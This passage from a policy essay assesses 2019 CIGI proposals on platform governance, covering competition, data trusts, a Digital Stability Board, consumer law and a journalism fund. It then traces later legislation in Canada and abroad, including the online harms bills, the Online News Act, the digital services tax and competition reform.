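| Mergers | All reviewed; the platform must prove a benefit | All digital deals reported; no new power to block | Deals of £25 million or more reported; usual test |

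Both laws are much weaker on mergers than Kimmelman proposed. Britain's test for which companies are covered is closer to his than the EU's is, but it takes longer to apply. The British regime began in January 2025, and the regulator made its first designations that October, for Google's search engine and for Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. The EU's duties have applied since March 2024. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Kimmelman had described the motive in 2019, when he wrote that platforms fear businesses will bypass them and deal with consumers directly.

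Interoperability has made less difference so far. Stan (2026), in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, reports that Meta opened WhatsApp group chats to outside apps in December 2026, and that only Balsio, a small app formerly called BirdyChat, supported them. Meta had opened one-to-one chats to BirdyChat and one other app, Haiket, in 2025, and the law allowed extra time for groups. Users must turn the feature on, and rival apps must encrypt their messages and complete Meta's onboarding process. No major rival has joined, and Kimmelman's argument depends on rivals wanting to connect. The EU rule covers only messages, so it does not open up Facebook's feed. Owen thought interoperability needed a shared international rule, and because the EU acted alone, Balsio can offer the connection only in Europe.

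Kimmelman's complaint that antitrust is slow has held up well. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020 to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and lost in November 2025. The judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. This also poses a problem for Kimmelman, because TikTok overcame Facebook's network effects without help from a regulator. It recommended videos from strangers, so new users did not need friends on the service.

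Antitrust authorities can also move faster than Kimmelman allowed. On 9 June 2026 the EU ordered Meta to give competing AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days, while an antitrust investigation continued. Meta planned to appeal, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). In The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026), the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, gives a reason Kimmelman would recognize: competition "can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". The EU issued the order under ordinary competition law, so an authority with emergency powers may be able to do part of the job he wanted to give a new body.

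### Data trusts

McDonald, a lawyer, thinks that campaigners who want to break up the technology companies have missed that the companies are already dividing themselves. In 2015 Google became part of a new holding company, Alphabet, alongside businesses such as the thermostat maker Nest and the urban technology company Sidewalk Labs. Alphabet has since moved parts of these businesses in and out of Google, often in ways that changed what the company had said about privacy.

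Antitrust deals with one company at a time, while a person's data may pass through a chain of subsidiaries, partners and contractors. One company's privacy promise may not bind the next. Companies can also put a risky business in a separate firm or base it in a country with lenient rules, much as they do to avoid tax. McDonald is wary of the phrase "platform governance" partly for this reason, since it leaves open who governs and how anyone enforces the result.

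His alternative is to attach duties to the data. In a trust, someone puts an asset under the control of trustees, who must manage it for named people or a stated purpose. The trustees must act in the beneficiaries' interests (a duty of loyalty) and do so competently (a duty of care). The asset could be data, software or the right to represent the people whom the data describe. If a group of patients put the rights over their health records in a trust, an app developer would need the trustees' permission to use the records, and the trustees could insist that the same conditions bind anyone who received them later. The trustees could still enforce these conditions if the developer then split in two.

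A trust also gives its beneficiaries a claim they can take to court themselves, whereas antitrust and most regulation depend on a government to investigate and impose penalties. Their effect therefore depends on how much influence that government has over the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, ignored three requests to testify before the International Grand Committee, but an investigation by the US Justice Department pushed down technology shares. McDonald also fears that if one powerful country wrote fiduciary duties into law, its values would spread to users everywhere, while people outside that country might be unable to enforce the duties.

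McDonald admits that the strongest objection is unequal access to justice, since a platform has far more money and expertise than the person suing it. He replies that people can assign their claims to trustees or advocates who act for many at once, and that eBay's online system settled 60 million disputes a year. The eBay example only weakly supports his case, because most of those disputes were between a buyer and a seller, and eBay had good reason to keep both of them happy. In a dispute about data, the platform would be the defendant. Pooling claims is a better answer, though the trustees would have to be paid.

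Getting the data into a trust is even harder. Facebook already holds its users' data and has little reason to give up control. McDonald asks governments to harmonize their fiduciary laws and make trusts less risky to try, but he prefers experiments to compulsion. He co-founded Digital Public, a company that builds such trusts, so he has an interest in the experiments going ahead. The experiments would probably suit new projects better than existing platforms.

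Practice since 2019 is consistent with this. In 2022 the Data Trusts Initiative, based at the University of Cambridge, backed three British pilots, two for health data and one for a local community. None of them governed a large platform's data. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates data intermediaries, companies that help people or businesses share data. An intermediary may not use the data for its own purposes, and if it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must act in their best interests. These obligations are close to McDonald's duty of loyalty, but platforms do not have to deal with intermediaries. In November 2025 the Commission proposed lighter rules and voluntary registration, hoping to help the market grow.

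### A Digital Stability Board

McDonald wants to work around governments' weakness in dealing with global companies, while Fay, in *Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework*, wants to strengthen governments' position. Fay, a former senior official at the Bank of Canada, compares platforms to banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators had let a few banks become very large and trusted that self-interest and reputation would keep them honest. The banks' products were so opaque that hardly anyone understood the risks.

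In 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, turned a weaker forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and told it to promote reform. In 2019 the FSB's plenary had 73 representatives, 59 of them from 25 countries and other jurisdictions and the rest from international financial institutions and standard-setting bodies. Members assess where the financial system is vulnerable, develop policies in response, and then monitor whether countries carry them out.

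Fay's Digital Stability Board would copy this process. A plenary of officials from member countries would set its goals, and working groups would include regulators, standards bodies, civil society and the platforms. The board would coordinate rules on privacy, AI, social media content, competition and elections, look for new risks, advise on good practice and pass its work to bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Its principles would apply globally but leave room for national values. It would start with an inventory of what others were already doing and later write a universal declaration on AI ethics.

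Girard, a specialist in standards at CIGI, proposes more practical work for the board. Standards are agreed specifications that let one company's screw fit another's hole, or one company's software read another's files. He cites a survey that found more than 200 organizations writing them for digital industries. Industry consortia had produced about 60 percent of the standards in information technology, and programmers increasingly settled standards on open-source sites. Those sites are good at fixing faults, but by the time a project reaches them, someone has already decided, without the public, whether to build the product and what it is for.

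Girard wants the board to make standards bodies follow the World Trade Organization's principles, which include openness, consensus and a real role for developing countries. Independent certifiers would check whether companies met the standards, under the slogan "one standard, one test". This would give Fay's third stage something definite to monitor. But the standards would be voluntary, and Girard complains that the big technology companies were being obstructive. Certification would have little effect on them unless governments or large customers insisted on it.

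Fay hoped that the International Grand Committee would launch the board. The committee had 11 member countries, but its parliamentarians could not commit their governments to anything. Fay and Medhora (2021), in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, took the plan to the G20 instead. They also made it tougher by giving the board access to platforms' data and algorithms and requiring the platforms to undergo peer review. They conceded that the companies would fight these requirements, but compared them to what regulators already demand of banks and drug makers.

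The comparison with banks is weakest here. The Financial Stability Board was not created by treaty and cannot force a country to act. It can get results because its members include central banks and supervisors that already license banks, inspect their books and set their capital requirements. In 2019 few countries had a regulator with similar power over platforms, so a Digital Stability Board would have had few powers to coordinate.

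A bank's safety is also easier to measure than a platform's. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) favours borrowing from financial regulation for advanced AI, but describes the limits of the analogy. A supervisor can check a bank's balance sheet because assets and liabilities must add up, but there are no such accounts for an AI system's capabilities. Those capabilities also change within weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs short of money, but no institution can do anything comparable once a harmful AI system has spread. Much of this applies to social media as well. No accounts show how much a platform has damaged an election, and a central bank cannot replace lost trust the way it can lend money.

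Politics is another difficulty. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), which makes a similar case for AI, describes financial regulators as working "largely above normal politics and geopolitics". Governments share a fear of banking panics but have no common view of online speech, and Fay himself notes that the United States and China were competing for supremacy in data and AI.

Haggart's paper assesses four proposals from outside the CIGI series: Facebook's Oversight Board, the UN free speech expert David Kaye's book *Speech Police*, Britain's *Online Harms White Paper* and a 2018 speech by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Haggart finds that the Oversight Board leaves power with Facebook and that Kaye never settles who would interpret human rights law. The British plan, in his view, is accountable to voters but contains little about other countries. He prefers Macron's approach,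 which comes closest to his own call for national systems that cooperate.

By that standard Fay's board does fairly well, since governments would run it and could adapt its principles. Membership is a problem, because Fay wanted a body open to all countries, while Haggart argues that undemocratic governments should not have the same rights in making the rules. Moving the plan to the G20 gave it more powerful sponsors but also brought in China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. A board limited to democracies would meet Haggart's condition but lose much of the global reach that was Fay's reason for having a board.

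CIGI continued to promote the idea, arguing in slides for the UN's trade and development body that "if we can regulate global banks, we can regulate global tech firms." Others proposed similar bodies. In 2021 Mastercard's *Setting principles for the digital economy* called for a G7 Data and Technology Forum and cited the FSB as a precedent. According to a Financial Times report reposted by The Living Library, SoftBank and IBM supported the forum, which would make recommendations and leave regulation to governments. Eurasia Group suggested a Geotechnology Stability Board.

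The G20 has not created Fay's board, and other organizations have taken on parts of the work he proposed for it. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the risks and benefits of AI, which resembles the first stage of Fay's plan, but for a single technology. The FSB now monitors AI as it relates to finance. Its chair, Bailey (2026), warned of the risks from the most advanced systems in the August 2026 *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that many scholars are doubtful about copying any single institution, and describes a patchwork of overlapping bodies as a possible alternative, though Fay wanted a new board because he thought a patchwork would not work.

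### Protection for information consumers

Penney, a legal scholar, proposes using consumer law, which governments already have. It developed to deal with sellers who know much more than buyers, and platforms know far more about their users than users know about them. Penney argues that it should now protect "information consumers", who, unlike shoppers, are also part of what the company sells and use the same services to take part in politics.

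Penney borrows several remedies from the regulation of food and drugs. Labels would show who runs an account, where it is based, whether it is automated and whether anyone has paid to promote it. Platforms notified of patently false material would have to remove it or show it to fewer people, and issue corrections much as manufacturers recall products. A platform that took reasonable care could avoid liability. Agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission would audit platforms' algorithms and moderation teams. New accounts would have limited functions until their users had behaved well for a while.

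The labels and audits are easier to defend than the duty to act on falsehoods. A laboratory can test milk for a banned preservative, but people often disagree about whether a political claim is false, so penalties would again push platforms to remove too much. Penney thinks his scheme would have a good chance of surviving a challenge under the US First Amendment because it builds on existing consumer law. A label seems more likely to survive such a challenge than an order to hide a post.

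The EU's Digital Services Act follows a similar division. It requires the largest platforms to have independent audits every year. Platforms must also label advertisements and give reasons when they remove posts, but they have no general duty to remove lawful falsehoods. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue check mark that had once shown a verified identity. Labels of the kind Penney wants can also mislead people if nobody checks them. When X started to display the country where an account is based, in November 2025, some of the locations were wrong.

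### A fund for journalism

Penney would reduce the supply of bad information, while Pickard proposes a global fund to pay for more good journalism. He argues that advertising no longer supports enough local, investigative and international reporting, and that subscriptions will save only some large or specialized publications. He mainly blames journalism's dependence on the market, but says that Facebook and Google made matters worse by taking most of the growth in digital advertising. He therefore wants both companies to pay into the fund. Journalists and members of the public would govern it, and the money would go where the need was greatest.

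Pickard suggests a one percent tax on the earnings of Facebook and Google's parent, Alphabet. Based on 2017 net income, Facebook would have owed $159.34 million and Alphabet $126.62 million, for a total of $285.96 million. Alphabet's amount is low because a one-off charge of almost $10 billion under that year's US tax reform reduced its net income. The same rate on their 2024 net income would raise about $1.6 billion.

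Google and Facebook had each pledged $300 million over three years for news projects, or about $200 million a year between them. Pickard calls such pledges insufficient, but the 2017 figure for his tax is only about 40 percent higher. The tax's main advantage is that the companies could not choose which publishers to help or stop paying when the publicity faded.

Pickard also mentions that Nishant Lalwani, then at the philanthropic organization Luminate, called for a $1 billion international fund supported by platforms, governments and philanthropists. Lalwani went on to lead the International Fund for Public Interest Media, which makes grants to news organizations in poorer countries. It has raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly from governments and foundations, and cannot levy taxes. The US Agency for International Development promised it up to $30 million in 2021, and the Trump administration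 dismantled the agency in 2025.

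## What followed in Canada and abroad

Governments have since adopted measures that resemble many of these proposals, but the resemblance doesn't show that officials got the ideas from the series. A policy document that cited one of the essays would be much better evidence, but such citations are hard to find. The lack of citations in statutes proves little, because statutes don't have footnotes. MediaWell, a research site run by the Social Science Research Council in New York, reposted CIGI's announcement of the series in October 2019, but this publicized the essays and isn't evidence that they influenced policy.

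Advisory roles are moderate evidence that the essays influenced policy, since a contributor can take an idea from an essay into government but may also have changed their mind by then. Kimmelman returned to the US Justice Department under President Biden, though he had worked there long before he wrote for CIGI. The closest connection is in Canada, where Owen and Tworek advised the federal government.

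### The Dublin meeting

CIGI planned to bring a network of scholars to Dublin in November 2019 to support the International Grand Committee. Some already knew the committee; openparliament.ca lists Owen and Tworek among the witnesses at its Ottawa meeting in May, five months before the collection came out. In his statement to that meeting, *Remarks by Taylor Owen* (2019), Owen argued that self-regulation and most forms of co-regulation would remain insufficient.

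Parliamentarians from eleven countries met in Dublin for a formal hearing on 7 November. Woods (2019), in *International Co-operation on Platform Governance*, mentions a workshop on international cooperation the day before, which would have suited visiting scholars better than the hearing. None of the five witnesses in the hearing's session on international collaboration represented CIGI, according to the transcript (Oireachtas, *Joint Committee on Communications, Climate Action and Environment díospóireacht*, 2019).

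One of the five was Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex. She proposed a statutory duty of care that applied to a platform's systems instead of to individual posts. A company would assess the risks created by how it selects, promotes and spreads material, then take steps to reduce them. Woods thought countries could agree on this duty more easily than on which posts to ban, and each could still set its own limits on speech. Canada's later online harms bills owe more to this idea than to anything in the CIGI series. Tambini discusses the duty of care in that series, but as a British plan.

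The members signed a declaration at the end. According to the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, they called for more cross-border coordination of regulation and committed themselves to working with governments and multilateral organizations to set up the structures for it. They also wanted a moratorium on micro-targeted political advertisements containing false or misleading information. Owen had used ad targeting as his example of a policy that countries should coordinate, so the declaration fits his framework. But witnesses with no connection to the collection made the same case. Frane Maroevic of the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network told the committee there were already more than 300 laws on the subject, most of them uncoordinated.

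The committee did not become the permanent institution Owen had hoped for. Damian Collins, the British MP who started it, lost the chair of his own parliamentary committee in January 2020. *The International Grand Committee on Platform Governance*, a page from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, mentions plans for meetings in Washington and Brussels but describes the committee in the past tense. Owen founded the centre, which is at McGill, and the page lists a CIGI address for inquiries, so the people involved had more reason than most to present the committee as still active.

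### Advice on online harms

In 2020 the Public Policy Forum, which had published Owen's 2018 report with Greenspon, set up the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression. Owen's centre led the research. The commissioners, who included the former chief justice Beverley McLachlin, reported in January 2021. They recommended a legal duty for platforms to act responsibly, a new regulator to enforce it, and a social media council to bring together platforms, civil society and citizens.

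The council closely resembles the one Tworek had proposed in the collection, and Owen could easily have passed the idea on. But ARTICLE 19 was also promoting councils, so the link is plausible but not established. The government took up the duty and the regulator but not the council.

In its first attempt, in July 2021, the Canadian government proposed that platforms deal with flagged posts within 24 hours, and critics replied that companies would delete lawful speech to be safe. Canadian Heritage then held nine workshops with a group of outside experts in 2022. The Government of Canada (2026) names both Owen and Tworek as members and credits the group's advice with "ultimately leading to Bill C-63", the Online Harms Act of February 2024. This is the best documented case of the series' contributors influencing a bill, although the government credits the whole group, which included specialists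 in extremism, child protection and law.

Bill C-63 would have given social media companies three main duties. They would have had to act responsibly by reducing users' exposure to seven kinds of harmful content, protect children through the design of their services, and block access to intimate images shared without consent and sexual material that exploits children. A Digital Safety Commission would have enforced these duties.

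The bill also contained changes to criminal and human rights law, including a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for crimes motivated by hatred. Civil liberties groups objected to these changes more than to the rules for platforms. The government agreed in December 2024 to split the bill, but Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament the next month, and the whole bill lapsed.

Owen reviewed progress twice while the bills were being written. In February 2022 he gave a talk, *Evaluating the state of the Platform Governance agenda*, on the rules that governments were introducing. In *About the Series* (2023), Tworek and Owen complained that research and policy were still too often divided by topic, and that bills on content had probably taken most of the headlines. They wanted one framework to connect Canada's bills on news, streaming, AI and competition. Owen had made the same complaint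 in 2019, so by his own account policy coordination, the first dimension of his framework, had not been put into practice. The Government of Canada partly funded the 2023 series, so officials were interested in the approach, though they may not have followed it.

### News, taxes and mergers

Canadian Heritage handled the Online News Act, the Department of Finance the digital services tax, and the industry department competition law.

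The Online News Act (Bill C-18) became law in June 2023. It requires dominant platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers whose work they make available, including through links. The government argued that publishers could not bargain fairly with companies that controlled so much of online advertising. Meta replied that publishers chose to post their stories on Facebook and gained readers from it. Some critics also objected on free-expression grounds, saying nobody should have to pay for a link. In August 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for users in Canada. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

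Pickard had also wanted platforms to pay for journalism, but through a tax on their earnings. A company can avoid the Online News Act by carrying no news, but it would still owe Pickard's tax. I doubt anyone drafting the Canadian law had his fund in mind, because Australia had passed a very similar bargaining law in 2021.

Taxing platforms exposed Canada to trade pressure from the United States. The Digital Services Tax Act of June 2024 imposed a three percent tax on large companies' revenue from Canadian users through online marketplaces, advertising, social media and the sale of user data. The United States objected that the tax discriminated against American firms. Canada answered that it depended on a company's size, not its nationality, and was a stopgap until countries agreed on a shared system at the OECD, though most of the companies large enough to pay were American. On 27 June 2025,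 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Canada said it would repeal the tax.

Trade pressure has also reached cultural policy. The United States has criticized the Online Streaming Act of 2023, which lets Canada's broadcasting regulator make foreign streaming services support Canadian programmes. In June 2026 the Canadian government moved to block new rules requiring streamers to help pay for those programmes, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*.

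Competition reform went much better. Parliament amended the Competition Act in June 2022, December 2023 and June 2024. It raised the penalties for abusing a dominant position and abolished a defence that had allowed harmful mergers if they saved enough money. The law now presumes that a merger harms competition if it gives the combined company more than 30 percent of a market, unless the companies prove otherwise.

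Kimmelman also wanted to put the burden of proof on the merging companies, but only for dominant platforms. The Canadian rule applies to every industry and relies on market share, a measure he distrusted. The 2023 amendments were part of the Affordable Housing and Groceries Act, and anger about food prices probably did more to get them passed than any essay about platforms.

### From AI law to chatbots

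Canada's first attempt at a general AI law was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but left much of that term's definition to later regulations. The bill also contained a new privacy law, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. Both died in January 2025, along with the Online Harms Act. TCIS (2025), an internet policy group, complained that this left Canada without a risk-based framework for such systems.

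Later that year the government appointed an AI Strategy Task Force and gave it 30 days to make recommendations. The official list of members, ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, puts Owen in the group on safe AI and public trust. He later told a parliamentary committee that the task force had few experts on governance or privacy and that he would probably have designed it differently, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Science and Research*.

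In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen (2026) recommended reviving the two dead bills instead of the AI act. An amended Online Harms Act would cover AI platforms as well as social media. The Digital Safety Commission could demand data, audit algorithms and punish companies that broke the rules. Chatbots would need procedures for users in a crisis. An amended privacy act would require labels on AI-generated material and let people move their data between services. Owen argued that other countries had shown a general AI law was unnecessary at first, though Canada might need one later.

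This argument was practical, since drafts of both laws already existed and using them would save time. Owen told the committee that both bills had received cross-party support, although the Conservatives had opposed the Online Harms Act. He also asked again for a central body to coordinate digital policy between departments, seven years after he first called the lack of coordination a problem.

In March 2026 the government reconvened its experts on online harms, who still included Owen and Tworek, to consider chatbots and other new issues. The subject had become urgent after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the 18-year-old attacker from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police, and the attacker had got round the ban with a second account.

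In a Canadian Press report carried by the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM, Owen and Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, wanted the new bill to cover chatbots. But Vivek Krishnamurthy, another law professor, warned that chatbots can harm people in different ways from social media, for example by making them emotionally dependent. He also noted that companies were building the same technology into ordinary software, so a law about chatbots might miss an AI feature in a word processor.

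Owen and Krishnamurthy also disagreed about keeping children off social media. Krishnamurthy thought an age limit was the wrong approach, because teenagers would get round it and adults would remain exposed to the same harmful designs. Owen suggested a temporary restriction until a regulator was in place and a company had shown that it complied with the rules.

### Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The digital rights group OpenMedia says in *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) that the bill repeats much of the first part of Bill C-63 and covers more kinds of service. The law firm Blakes notes that the bill keeps C-63's seven categories of harmful content. Another firm, McCarthy Tétrault, says penalties could reach the greater of C$10 million or three percent of a company's global revenue, and could be higher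 for offences.

The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that a federal bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful answers and have procedures for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details.

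Social media companies would have to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, but a company could win an exemption by giving the Digital Safety Commission a satisfactory plan for protecting children. Owen had suggested very similar rules in April, while he was advising the government. There was also other pressure for an age limit. Australia's had taken effect in December 2025, and members of the governing Liberal Party had voted for one in April. The exemption is more distinctive, and a link to Owen is likely but unproven. That link would not be to the 2019 collection, which proposed neither an age limit nor rules for chatbots.

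The most practical objection is about timing. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, points out that the bill sets no criteria or deadline for exemptions and relies on a commission that does not exist yet. A Conservative MP cited the government's own estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. Platforms might therefore check the ages of millions of Canadians, including adults, before receiving an exemption that made the checks unnecessary. Liberal MPs defend the scheme as an "earned exemption model". Laidlaw has proposed delaying the age limit until the commission can judge the companies' plans.

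MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) says that a blanket ban could fail a challenge under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that a French ban failed on free-expression grounds. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reports that OpenMedia has asked for a more independent commission and for safety plans that protect users' rights.

Hate speech is the other main dispute. The Conservatives want the bill to use criminal law's narrower definition of hate speech. The government replies that the bill cannot send anyone to prison and does not order platforms to remove hate speech. Companies would only have to address it in their safety plans, perhaps by recommending it to fewer people. Owen made a similar point when he asked Conservative MPs, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?"

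That answers a complaint about recommendations well, but the critics also worry, as Tambini and Docquir did in 2019, that the threat of fines will lead companies to delete lawful posts. A duty that applies to systems reduces this danger but doesn't eliminate it.

The bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December 2026, with amendments due in the new year. *Government open to amending digital safety bill* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the culture minister, Marc Miller, thought the bill's protections for free expression were adequate but was open to "reasonable" changes. The Liberals now have a majority, so the bill is much more likely to pass than Bill C-63 was.

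### Owen's ratings and the Canadian record

Canada has tried most of the policies in Owen's table, so its record is a test of his prediction that the low-risk ones would be safe to implement.

| Policy | Owen's rating | Outcome in Canada by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civic journalism | Low | Tax credits since 2019; the Online News Act led Meta to block news |
| Digital literacy | Low | Federal grants since 2019 |
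| Ad transparency | Low | Public registries of political ads since June 2019 |
| Research | Low | Rules on access to platform data died with Bill C-63 |
| Fair taxation | Low | Passed in 2024, abandoned in 2025 |
| Antitrust and merger rules | Moderate | Passed in stages from 2022 to 2024 |
| Bot identification | Moderate | A labelling rule died with Bill C-63 |
| Content moderation and liability | High | Bill C-63 died; Bill C-34 is in committee |
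| Data rights | High | Bill C-27 died; a new privacy bill appeared in June 2026 |
| Algorithmic accountability | High | The AI act died; Bill C-34 would cover chatbots |

The high ratings have held up well, since Canada had not passed a major new law on any of those policies seven years later. This was partly bad luck, as Bills C-63 and C-27 died when Trudeau suspended Parliament, not because MPs voted them down.

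Owen's low-risk ratings proved less accurate. Canada had already begun to subsidize journalism, fund digital literacy and require registries of political ads before the collection appeared, so the success of those policies doesn't test his prediction. The digital services tax does test it, and the tax failed, while the competition reforms he considered riskier passed and stayed in force. Owen judged risk by complexity and consensus but didn't account for foreign retaliation. The tax fell mainly on American companies, whose government could threaten Canadian exports, whereas the competition reforms applied to Canadian grocers as well as American platforms.

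The risk also depends on the method. Owen's table puts two ways of funding journalism in a single row, but paying for newsrooms out of general taxation caused little trouble with the platforms, while making the platforms pay led one of them to drop news altogether.

Owen's other scale, the level at which countries should act, was more useful for understanding the digital services tax. He had assigned fair taxation to international collaboration, but Canada went ahead alone after the OECD talks stalled, which left it exposed to pressure from the United States. On competition, he recommended national merger rules and international coordination on antitrust, but Canada handled both on its own.

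Few people objected to giving researchers access to data, but the proposal was held up because the government had put it in the same bill as the rules on hate speech.
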